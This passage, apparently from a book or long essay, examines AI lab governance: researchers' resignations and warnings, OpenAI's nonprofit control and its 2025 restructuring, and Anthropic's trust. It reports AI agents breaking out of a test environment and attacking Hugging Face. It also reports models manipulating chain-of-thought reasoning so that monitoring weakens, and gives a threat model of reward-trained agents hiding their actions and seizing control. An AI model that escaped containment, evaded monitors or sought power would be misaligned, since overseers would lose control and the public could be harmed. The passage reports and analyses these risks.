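Sutskever could take his complaints about Altman to the other directors because he was one of them. Most researchers hardly know their directors, and going over a manager's head is risky. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, says OpenAI formally warned him after he shared a memo with directors about the company's weak protection against spies. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 for leaking information and denied that his security concerns were the reason.

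Directors who receive such a warning also have to decide whether it is right. An outside tester who tried GPT-4 months before release found that it would help plan a terrorist attack. He told a member of OpenAI's board that the directors needed to try the model themselves. He later concluded that the company had been doing much more safety work than he could see, and that releasing the model was probably for the best. His warning was still useful, because directors who had tried the model could have asked managers what they were doing about the problem.

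### Speaking up without leaving

Jakub Pachocki succeeded Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist in 2024. In *An Alien Mind* (6 September 2026), he called for "extreme caution" and wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until labs shared minimum safety standards, which he wanted auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce.

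Pachocki also gave outsiders a technical reason for concern. OpenAI has relied heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working on a task, to check for bad intentions. He reported that this check was becoming less reliable because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing out their reasoning. A critic outside the company could only have suspected this.

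Pachocki directs much of the research he warned about. He wrote that OpenAI focuses on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems develop their own successors, because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He also argued that people need smarter models to defend against other dangerous AI. Kahn (2026) called this reasoning circular in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, because it means responding to the danger of powerful AI by building more powerful AI. On the day Pachocki's essay appeared, OpenAI said it had made strong progress towards its goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

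OpenAI had already paused some training before the essay appeared, after its AI agents broke out of a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The pause therefore isn't evidence that the essay changed OpenAI's plans. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own "as needed", but he didn't name a test result that would trigger this, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the company has kept its word.

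#### The July 2026 letter

Pachocki had also signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter that employees of several AI companies published in late July, days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask any company to slow down, and wrote that each was under intense pressure not to do so alone. Amodei, Leike and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao also signed. Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’* soon reported 1,293 signatories.

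About 96% of OpenAI's staff signed the letter that brought Altman back in 2023. Only about 3% signed the 2026 letter, compared with nearly 10% at Anthropic and 2% at Google, according to a count by Andrew Trask that Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Trask took his staff numbers from LinkedIn, so the percentages are rough. The 2026 signers did not threaten to resign, and they asked for something a government could do only with other countries' agreement.

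Their employers had little reason to resist the letter. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of human extinction from AI, complained that phrases such as "address emerging risks" hid how bad those risks were. Mowshowitz replied that the vagueness was deliberate and allowed people with different views to sign.

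The letter gave lawmakers information they might not have heard from the companies' lobbyists. In Axios' *Helen Toner on the AI risk "you could not really talk about"*, Toner had described how often the labs' policy teams say something different from what their own researchers think. In early September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the labs to agree on a framework for pacing development, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026). By then they also had the attack to worry about, so it is unclear how much the letter influenced them.

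### Resigning in public

Jacob Coxon spent three years at OpenAI on pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. In May 2026 he moved to Anthropic because he thought it was more open about safety, according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*. He raised his concerns with his managers there and considered a safety role, but decided even this would make him "complicit in the race". On 8 September he resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

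His complaint was mostly about the future. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. Exame's *Aos 27 anos, ele trabalhou no ChatGPT e no Claude* (2026) reports that he believes the leaders of both companies sincerely want to develop AI safely, and that he blames competition. His resignation therefore shows what one well-placed researcher expects, but it provides little evidence of misconduct at Anthropic.

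Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that other researchers had resigned with similar warnings. Coxon's post drew more than 170 million views, likely in part because colleagues who stayed at Anthropic backed him. Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Hirschman worried that exit would deprive an organisation of voice, but Coxon's exit gave others an occasion to speak, and Hubinger could do so without giving up his job.

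Coxon's later conduct weakened his standing somewhat. He told a Fox News interviewer that he had not worked with third parties on his campaign, but Pirate Wires reported that a communications firm had been arranging interviews for him. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* noted that the Pirate Wires report did not challenge his claims about the danger. He also still owned OpenAI shares, which he called "blood money" before promising to give their full value to AI safety organisations.

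Lawmakers took an interest, and the speaker of New York's city council asked Coxon to testify. Anthropic went ahead with its stock market listing in November. On the day of the listing, Coxon told AFP outside the company's headquarters that only political action would slow the companies, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

### What keeps researchers quiet

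AI companies pay their researchers partly in shares that vest, or become theirs, only after some time at the company. Coxon left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. Giving up those shares made his warning more believable, because he no longer gained if Anthropic's value rose. It also shows why such warnings are rare. A colleague with the same fears, a mortgage and several million dollars in shares vesting next spring has a strong reason to stay quiet until then, and she may have more shares due to vest after that.

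Until May 2024, OpenAI added to this pressure by asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that anyone who refused could lose shares that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI that April, refused to sign even though he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth.

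Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he had not known about the provision. Piper then published company documents, bearing his signature, that allowed OpenAI to take back vested shares. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them, except where the company had made the same promise in return. In July 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of Anthropic's severance agreements had also barred criticism, and said the company was removing those terms.

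Former employees can now criticise OpenAI more freely. Kokotajlo became one of the best-known critics of the AI race, and in 2026 he told Coxon that quitting was the right decision. But confidentiality agreements still cover what employees learn at work. Coxon and Hubinger could both say that AI might kill everyone without revealing anything confidential. Whistleblower laws matter most to a researcher who knows something specific, such as that her lab skipped a particular test before a release, because disclosing it is more useful than a general warning and puts her in more danger.

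### Founding a rival

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left the company at the end of 2020. Several colleagues followed, and together they founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei has denied that he left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, and has said that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision when you could pursue your own with people you trust. Some of the group had led OpenAI's work on GPT-3, the most capable language model of its time, but OpenAI continued without them and released ChatGPT less than two years later.

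Anthropic gave its founders a say over safety that they had lacked at OpenAI. They held back Claude in 2022, and in 2023 they published the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what Anthropic must do as its models become more dangerous. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar policies. The founders also created a strong competitor to OpenAI. Investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion in its November 2026 share offering, more than the $1.25 trillion that OpenAI had reportedly reached in a private funding round that month. If OpenAI now hurries a release because it fears Anthropic, the founders' decision to leave contributed to that haste.

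Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence the next month. The company planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, so that commercial pressure would not affect its research. It had released no product by the end of 2025, though investors had valued it at $32 billion. By then Sutskever had become more open to gradual releases, because he thought people need to see powerful AI to take it seriously.

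Sutskever's company has probably added less to the commercial race than Anthropic has, but it has published very little, so outsiders cannot tell whether its research is any safer. When he supported the July 2026 letter, he wrote that pacing works only if countries do it together, and that "a bad implementation can make things worse". Having his own lab has evidently not convinced him that one careful company is enough.

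### Paul Christiano joins OpenAI's board

Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model using people's judgements of its answers. He left to found the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later advised the US government on testing AI models. On 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon resigned, OpenAI announced that Christiano would return as a director.

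He is a director of OpenAI's nonprofit and a member of its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can stop a model release. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he is a nonvoting observer on the for-profit company's board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) described him as joining both boards, which overstates his role at the company.

Christiano kept his government post as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations, including those of rivals' models. This prevents an obvious conflict of interest, but it takes one of the government's most experienced evaluators away from evaluations. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reported criticism that AI companies hire senior officials to influence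 regulation. The recusals do not fully answer that criticism, because his contacts and reputation are useful to OpenAI even if he never works on matters involving the company in government.

#### His reasons and his estimates

Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, argued that the danger could arrive very soon. He expected full automation of AI research to take several months to several years. After that, each improvement would produce more and better automated researchers, which would then find further improvements. He was unsure whether this feedback would be strong enough to overcome limits on computing power. If it is, six months could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

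Christiano was also concerned that companies train AI agents by rewarding them for results. An agent trained this way might learn to gain power and hide its actions whenever that earns more reward. He thought recent incidents showed that this risk was more than theoretical. If companies build superintelligence before solving this problem, he expects humans to lose control of it permanently, and most people could die.

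He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. That works out to about 6% in each of the second and third years, so he expected the danger to grow. He said the figures were subjective beliefs that show roughly how big he thinks the problem is, and that he did not base them on a precise model.

Christiano wrote that neither OpenAI nor the industry in general was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He joined the board because he believed that OpenAI could reduce it significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion". A developer can slow down, publish evidence about its risks and help write shared standards without waiting for a treaty. Christiano said that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge every developer by behaviour and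 results that outsiders can verify.

#### His warnings as a director

Two months later Christiano was more worried. He gave three public lectures in Toronto in November, and *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reported that figure as his new one-year estimate. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reported that he now put the chance that AI progress would keep accelerating at about two-thirds, up from a half in September, though he had little confidence in the data. He also complained that companies hold the key information. Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had spent weeks studying private data at Anthropic and reached a similar conclusion, but could not publish their results.

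News reports from Toronto carried other numbers, which were estimates of different outcomes. Christiano compared the chance of an AI takeover to a coin flip, but only if the world builds AI as fast as possible, which he does not expect. He also gave "maybe 20 percent" as the chance that misaligned AI would disrupt ordinary life within a year through death, enslavement or collateral damage, a broader category than takeover.

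Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, thought that Christiano's seat on the board undermined his warnings. If Christiano believes them, Wilkins asked, why isn't he ripping the wires out of the walls? A director has one vote among several and cannot shut the company down alone, but it is fair to ask what Christiano has achieved. He has said that AI labs should stop their work on better algorithms "right now", but outsiders cannot see whether he has argued for this in the boardroom or how the other directors answered.

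Christiano's best means of persuasion may be the threat to resign. If he resigned and said that the SSC had ignored a serious danger, lawmakers and OpenAI's staff would probably listen, since they already know how seriously he takes the risk. OpenAI's managers know this, which should make them more willing to answer his questions. But he can resign only once, and afterwards he would no longer see the committee's evidence.

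### "If I leave, someone less careful takes my place"

Researchers who fear the technology often say they stay because a less careful person would replace them. The strength of this reason depends on how much influence they have. If a safety lead persuades her managers to delay one in five risky releases, and her successor would manage one in ten, her staying delays one extra risky release in every ten. If her managers never listen to her, a less careful successor would do no worse, and she does not have this reason to stay. Leike seems to have been close to that position by May 2024, because he could not get the computing power his work needed.

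The argument applies differently to people who make models more capable. A pre-training researcher usually makes few decisions about safety, so it matters less whether her successor is careful. She might say instead that the lab would build the same model without her. If so, her staying does less harm, but she still has no positive reason to do the work. Thousands of people at competing labs can say the same, and if they all act on it, they all keep building. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, wrote beside his signature on the July letter that no one "is willing to stop unilaterally".

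One reply is that very few people can do this work, so replacing one of them takes a lab time. This is most plausible when a whole team leaves. A former colleague called Coxon a "normal researcher", and there is no sign that his absence slowed Anthropic. Researchers who leave also often take their skills to a competitor, as Leike did.

A researcher who leaves also alerts others to the risk, especially when leaving is expensive. Coxon probably had far more effect by alerting others than through any delay to Anthropic's research. But a departing researcher can tell the public only what she already knows, and she will learn nothing about the next model. Someone in Hubinger's position can speak several times, with new information each time, if the employer tolerates it.

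Leaving can also create a new competitor, but this counts against it only if the researcher, or the people who follow her, would build another frontier lab. Coxon plans to work for a nonprofit, and Kokotajlo did not start an AI company. Amodei's group started Anthropic, so the case for their departure depends on whether Anthropic's example has done more to improve safety at other labs than its competition has done to rush them.

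Nobody can know what OpenAI would have become if Amodei's group had stayed. They might have spent years losing arguments while making OpenAI's models more powerful. Or they might still have been senior researchers there in November 2023, when the directors who dismissed Altman needed a successor the staff would follow.

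## Putting a nonprofit in control

OpenAI's founders tried to protect its mission from the ambitions of any one leader or investor by giving control to a nonprofit, which has no shareholders. A nonprofit can control a company without putting up most of the money or taking most of the profit. It can hold most of the votes, hold a special class of shares that elects the directors, or act as the managing partner in a partnership with investors.

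The company can then sell shares to investors and pay its staff in shares, while the people who choose its directors owe their loyalty to a charitable purpose. If they neglect that purpose, few people can sue. In Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated, usually only a nonprofit's own directors and the state attorney general can do so. The attorney general represents the beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

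Few American companies are controlled by a nonprofit. Since 1969, tax law has generally stopped private foundations from holding more than a fifth of a business. OpenAI's nonprofit avoids that limit because it counts as a public charity.

### From donations to capped profits

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a research laboratory funded by donations. Its founding certificate committed it to AI technology that would "benefit the public" and to open-sourcing that technology "when applicable", according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review. OpenAI's 2018 charter added the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Donors had pledged $1 billion but gave only about $130 million in total, and the founders concluded that computing power would cost billions.

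In 2017 OpenAI's founders discussed adding a for-profit company and fell out over who would control it. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted most of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. In an email that later became evidence in Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever and Brockman told him that the proposed terms could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". In the same email they told Altman they didn't understand why being chief executive mattered so much to him. Musk stopped his regular donations, suggested that his car company Tesla absorb OpenAI, and left the board in February 2018. *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026) reports that he later sued over OpenAI's commercial turn and lost because he had waited too long.

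The founders did not trust one another with sole control of AGI, so they had a practical reason, besides their ideals, to keep the nonprofit in charge.

In 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" partnership, which the nonprofit managed through a company it owned. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of their money, and everything above that would go to the nonprofit. The cap for the first investors was 100 times, so one who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If her share of the profits came to $5 billion, the nonprofit would get the other $4 billion.

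The cap therefore mattered only if OpenAI became enormously valuable. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calculates that a cap of 100 times would have limited Microsoft's return on its investment of about $13 billion to $1.3 trillion. OpenAI set lower multiples for later investors, so Microsoft's real limit was probably much lower. But The Economist reported in 2023 that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, doubling roughly every four years.

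OpenAI also excluded AGI from its commercial licences, and the nonprofit's board would decide when the company had built it. In principle, the board could have denied Microsoft access to the company's most valuable technology.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

By late 2024 investors were asking for ordinary shares. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion that autumn on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*. In December OpenAI announced that its for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation (PBC) in which the nonprofit would hold shares but no longer have control. The nonprofit would run charitable projects in areas such as health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the plan, pointed out that the PBC's directors would at best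 have to balance the mission against shareholders' interests.

The campaigners' main objection was that shares could not make up for lost control. In Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, they argued that OpenAI's mission was to make sure AGI benefits everyone, which is different from building AGI. A rich nonprofit without control could pay for medical research but could not stop OpenAI from releasing a dangerous model. In February 2025, OpenAI's board rejected a $97.4 billion offer for the nonprofit's assets from a group led by Musk, saying that OpenAI was not for sale, although it was preparing to exchange the nonprofit's control for shares.

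Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had been reviewing the conversion since October 2024 with outside lawyers and a financial adviser. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control, after what the Delaware Department of Justice called "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. The two attorneys general then negotiated conditions for a revised plan. Fortune (2025) reported that Bonta agreed not to oppose the revised plan in court.

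### The October 2025 structure

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into OpenAI Group PBC and replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26%, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

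The investor who put in $10 million would now keep all $5 billion, and the Foundation would have to rely on its own shares. It can spend money sooner than it could have under the caps, but it has given up its claim on investors' largest gains. New investors have also diluted its holding. Not For Private Gain (2026) put the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion in September 2026, about 23% of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation that March.

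The Foundation would keep control even if its stake fell to 5%, because its Class N shares give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also gives the Foundation's board the power to remove directors, but does not call that power "sole". Other shareholders may therefore be able to remove a director, though they could not choose the replacement.

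Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reported that dismissing the chief executive now requires the votes of two-thirds of the company's nonemployee directors, rather than a simple majority of the nonprofit's board. The report relies on an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk. On a board with eight nonemployee directors, three could block Altman's removal. But the new rule would have made his removal easier in November 2023, when the three independent directors needed Sutskever's vote. They could have acted without him if only nonemployees had counted.

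Microsoft also gained from the new terms. An independent panel must now confirm any claim that OpenAI has built AGI, and Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 even if the panel confirms the claim. The nonprofit's board can therefore no longer end Microsoft's access by declaring that OpenAI has built AGI.

### The attorneys general's conditions

The most important condition requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. Suppose fixing a security weakness would delay a model by three months and cost $2 billion in sales. Directors of an ordinary PBC could weigh the lost sales against the danger, but OpenAI's directors would have to ignore the shareholders' loss.

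How much this rule protects the public depends on which decisions count as safety decisions. Stopping a release because the model helps people make weapons clearly counts. Buying a million more chips may affect the danger more than any single release, but it looks like an ordinary business decision. Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI has not published how it interprets the phrase.

The Foundation also kept the Safety and Security Committee, which can stop a release. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, can attend all of the company's board meetings but cannot be a director. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise the campaign, called the committee's power and the mission-only rule "silver linings", according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*.

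Several other conditions protect the structure. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell its main assets or, with some exceptions, create new shares with the right to vote on directors. The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or to weaker rights for its Class N shares. That office can hire experts to examine the proposal at the Foundation's expense. Delaware's attorney general must also receive advance notice of significant governance changes.

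These rights entitle the attorneys general to notice, but neither gained a simple veto. Under the California agreement, the Foundation's board decides whether to give up the Class N shares. If the board chose to surrender control, California's attorney general would have three weeks to study the proposal and persuade a court to stop it. Both attorneys general are elected, and their successors may take less interest in OpenAI.

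The company is also responsible for applying some of the conditions to itself. Most of its directors must be independent, but the board decides which directors qualify. Directors who serve on both boards must take yearly training on their separate duties, provided by the company's compliance officer and outside lawyers. These arrangements are common in business but offer weak protection if the company's interests diverge from the mission.

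### Two boards with nearly the same members

The Foundation can judge the company independently only if its directors are willing to overrule the company's directors. When Not For Private Gain checked in early September 2026, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board, so all the others would have had to overrule a board they belonged to. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes the Foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman.

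The attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to name a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. Christiano, who joined that board in September and is only an observer on the company's, appears to fill the seat under Delaware's wording. California's agreement refers to "one current" nonprofit director besides Kolter. Read strictly, that would exclude Christiano, because it means someone who already had a seat in October 2025. Even if he qualifies, the two directors without company seats are still a small minority of the Foundation's board.

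Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* that two bank chief executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards in July 2026, which increased the overlap. Not For Private Gain added that their companies are large enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website. A customer may care a great deal about safety but also has a business reason to want better models soon.

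The Foundation also seems to have few people to help it supervise the company. The company must provide it with staff and research access free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement over what the Foundation reasonably needs. Yet Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone supervises the company full-time, and the Foundation had no chief executive. At the Musk trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have been describing the Foundation's whole role.

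The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in 2023, although it could not keep him out. Critics have still called the nonprofit's control an illusion, and one of them, Weissman, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that there was no evidence of the nonprofit "ever imposing its values on the for-profit". Given the dismissal, that claim was too strong even then. Kolter has since testified that his committee formally asked twice for a model to be delayed and met no resistance, which is evidence that the Foundation has some influence over releases. It has not yet publicly opposed the company on a decision that would mean losing a major investor or the chief executive.

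#### A possible share listing

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, but said some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company. By September, Altman had moved the likely date to 2027 and said it was an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). In November, Brockman said he expected the company to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

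A listing would not in itself end the Foundation's control, but it would expose the directors to more lawsuits. Shareholders in a private PBC need 2% of the shares to sue over how directors balance its interests, which is about $17 billion of stock at OpenAI's March valuation. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough. An investor angry about a delayed model could argue that the delay had little to do with safety, so the mission-only rule did not apply. A shareholder worried about safety could also sue, but this is less likely because most people buy shares to make money.

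### The drift argument

OpenAI has changed its structure repeatedly to attract money, and each change has given investors more. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for a similar process in listed companies. Suppose a clean factory's shares trade at $100, and a bidder who plans to save money by polluting the river offers $110. A shareholder with one vote in a million may prefer a clean river, but her vote almost certainly won't decide the outcome, so she takes the extra $10. If most shareholders reason like this, the bidder wins. Directors who see this coming may start polluting before any bid, to keep the share price high and their jobs safe.

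Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, first applied the idea to AI companies in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023). His earlier work casts doubt on whether good intentions in a charter are enough. *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2021), written with Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel, examined more than 100 sales of companies to private equity firms under state laws that let directors protect employees and communities. The directors won gains for shareholders and themselves but very little for anyone else. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) have similar freedom to protect other groups, and outsiders have just as little power to make them do so.

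Hart and Zingales's takeover story doesn't fit OpenAI, because a bidder could not gain control by buying investors' stakes. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* instead attributes the pressure to "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who own a share of the future profits and whom the company cannot easily replace. Unlike ordinary shareholders, who can usually only sell when they are unhappy, superstakeholders can also take away the company's researchers or computers. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off access to its servers.

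The reversal of Altman's dismissal, this chapter's main example, was unusually fast. OpenAI's structure changed more slowly, and each change had a sensible explanation. The research lab needed more money than donations provided, so it accepted investors with capped returns. When larger investors disliked the caps, OpenAI planned to raise them and then removed them. These changes reduced the nonprofit's claim on the profits without anyone having to oppose its mission.

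The argument is weaker at explaining why the Foundation still appoints the board. When the Harvard chapter appeared in March 2025, OpenAI still planned to end the nonprofit's control. Seven months later, the investors who wanted ordinary shares were as powerful as ever, but the nonprofit kept control because two attorneys general could take a charity to court. The nonprofit's own directors had supported the plan to give up control, so if the attorneys general had done nothing, the nonprofit would probably be a rich charity today with no power over OpenAI's models.

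Some scholars worry about the opposite danger, that guardians whom investors cannot remove may be mistaken or may use a company for their own causes. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, argue that OpenAI and Anthropic both raise billions from investors who want a profit, then let self-appointed people decide how much of it to sacrifice. The ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's kept an independent board for its social mission after Unilever bought it in 2000, and the board and Unilever ended up fighting in court. The objection is fair, but OpenAI's recent history offers more evidence of guardians giving way than of their sacrificing too much profit.

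### OpenAI's case for raising more money

OpenAI argues that it needs enormous amounts of capital to carry out its mission. When it announced the 2024 plan, it wrote that investors would provide that much only in exchange for conventional shares and "less structural bespokeness". A lab that falls far behind cannot study the most capable models, and its safety methods may matter little to the companies that build them. When a group of nonprofits and labour leaders asked Bonta to protect the charity's assets, OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused them of "serious misconceptions" about its commitment to its founding principles.

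OpenAI needs more money than donors can provide. It raised $122 billion in March 2026, about three times its previous largest round, and no donor gives on that scale. But investors put in this record sum after the nonprofit had kept control, which weakens the argument that they needed it to give control up. The caps on investors' returns may have been the obstacle instead. Investors may also have accepted the nonprofit's control because they expected it never to be used against them, in which case their willingness to invest is a bad sign for the mission.

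The argument also has no obvious stopping point. If the mission requires being at the frontier, then any concession that brings in enough money serves the mission, even one that weakens the Foundation. A board that accepts this reasoning needs to decide in advance what it would refuse to give up, even if refusing meant falling behind. The 2025 conditions set some of these limits for OpenAI.

### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

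DeepMind, a London AI lab, sought similar protection after it had sold itself. Google bought it in 2014, and DeepMind's founders negotiated a ban on military uses of its technology and a promise of an ethics board. In 2019, Hal Hodson reported in The Economist's magazine *1843* that a separate agreement would put any AGI that DeepMind built under that board's control. Google never publicly named the board's members.

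The founders also wanted a new legal structure, because they thought a single company should not control such powerful technology. Parmy Olson described the attempt in the Wall Street Journal in 2021 and later in her book *Supremacy* (2024). One version would have made DeepMind a "global interest company", using a British legal form common among charities, while Google kept funding it. The talks went on for years, and DeepMind's leaders told staff that independence was coming. In 2021 the leaders told staff that Google had ended the talks. Two years later Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group, to form Google DeepMind.

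DeepMind had little to bargain with. Google owned all its shares and covered its losses of hundreds of millions of pounds a year. DeepMind's researchers could have threatened to leave together, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023, but they would have needed another company to pay for their computing power, and that company would probably have wanted control as well. By agreeing, Google would have given up control of a research group that was becoming more important to its business every year.

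OpenAI's nonprofit existed before its investors arrived, so charity law applied to any attempt to remove its control. DeepMind's founders had no such legal protection, and when Google refused to give the lab independence, no attorney general could intervene. A lab that wants an owner who will protect its mission is therefore much more likely to get one before it sells its shares than afterwards. Even an independent DeepMind would have depended on Google's money, much as OpenAI depended on Microsoft's computers.

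### What foundation-owned companies can teach

Foundations have controlled large businesses in Denmark for generations. The brewer J.C. Jacobsen set up the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy. Each foundation has about three-quarters of the votes in its company but less than a third of the shares. Both spend the dividends they receive on science and other public purposes.

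Research on foundation-owned companies is mostly favourable. Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and Kuhn, in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), found that Danish foundation-owned companies live longer than comparable companies, borrow less and replace their managers less often. Their profits don't seem to suffer much. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites work by Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen that found these companies did relatively well financially. But founders tend to give foundations healthy companies, so some of the difference may come from the businesses themselves.

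Hansmann and Thomsen also found that foundation ownership works better when the foundation's directors are somewhat separate from the company's managers, and when the directors think of themselves as the company's real owners. OpenAI's overlapping boards lack most of that separation, and Taylor's description of the nonprofit as a grantmaker doesn't sound much like an owner's.

A determined foundation can enforce its wishes. In 2025, Novo Nordisk replaced its chief executive after its share price collapsed. The Foundation then demanded faster changes to the board, and the chairman and six other directors left when they couldn't agree with it. The Foundation's chairman, Lars Rebien Sørensen, took over as chairman of the company. Employees didn't follow the old leaders to a rival, and the company kept its factories and patents. But the Foundation was trying to improve the business, so it didn't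 need to ask investors for a sacrifice.

A company's long life also does not show that it cares for outsiders. A foundation holds most of the shares in the German engineering company Bosch, though a separate trust has the votes. Bosch paid a €90 million fine in 2019 for its part in the diesel emissions scandal. A patient owner protects a company from short-sighted investors, but does not necessarily prevent it from harming the public unless its charter and directors make that the purpose.

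The greatest difference between OpenAI and most Danish foundation-owned companies is how they pay for growth. The Danish companies rely on profits and modest borrowing, so they rarely need new investors. When Carlsberg wanted to buy much of the British brewer Scottish & Newcastle, its foundation changed its own charter in 2007 so that Carlsberg could sell more shares while the foundation kept most of the votes with a smaller stake. Carlsberg needed money on that scale once in a generation, but OpenAI has needed it almost every year, and each new group of investors can ask for changes. OpenAI's Foundation can turn away a particular investor, but it can't refuse them all unless OpenAI eventually earns enough to buy its own computing power.

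## A trust that elects the directors: Anthropic

Anthropic also wanted people without a financial motive to choose its directors, but instead of putting a charity above the company, it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) in 2023. The LTBT is a small group of trustees who elect most of the board and don't gain from Anthropic's profits or a higher share price. OpenAI's Foundation, by contrast, owns a large block of OpenAI's shares, so it gains when the company's value rises.

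Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that being a public benefit corporation (PBC) does not make the company's directors answerable to the public. Directors elected by investors have good reason to please them, so Anthropic gave a trust the power to elect most of the board.

Anthropic described the current voting rules in the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026 and amended on 2 November. Anthropic and its founders then sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, and trading began on 19 November. The shares closed that day at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

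### The trustees

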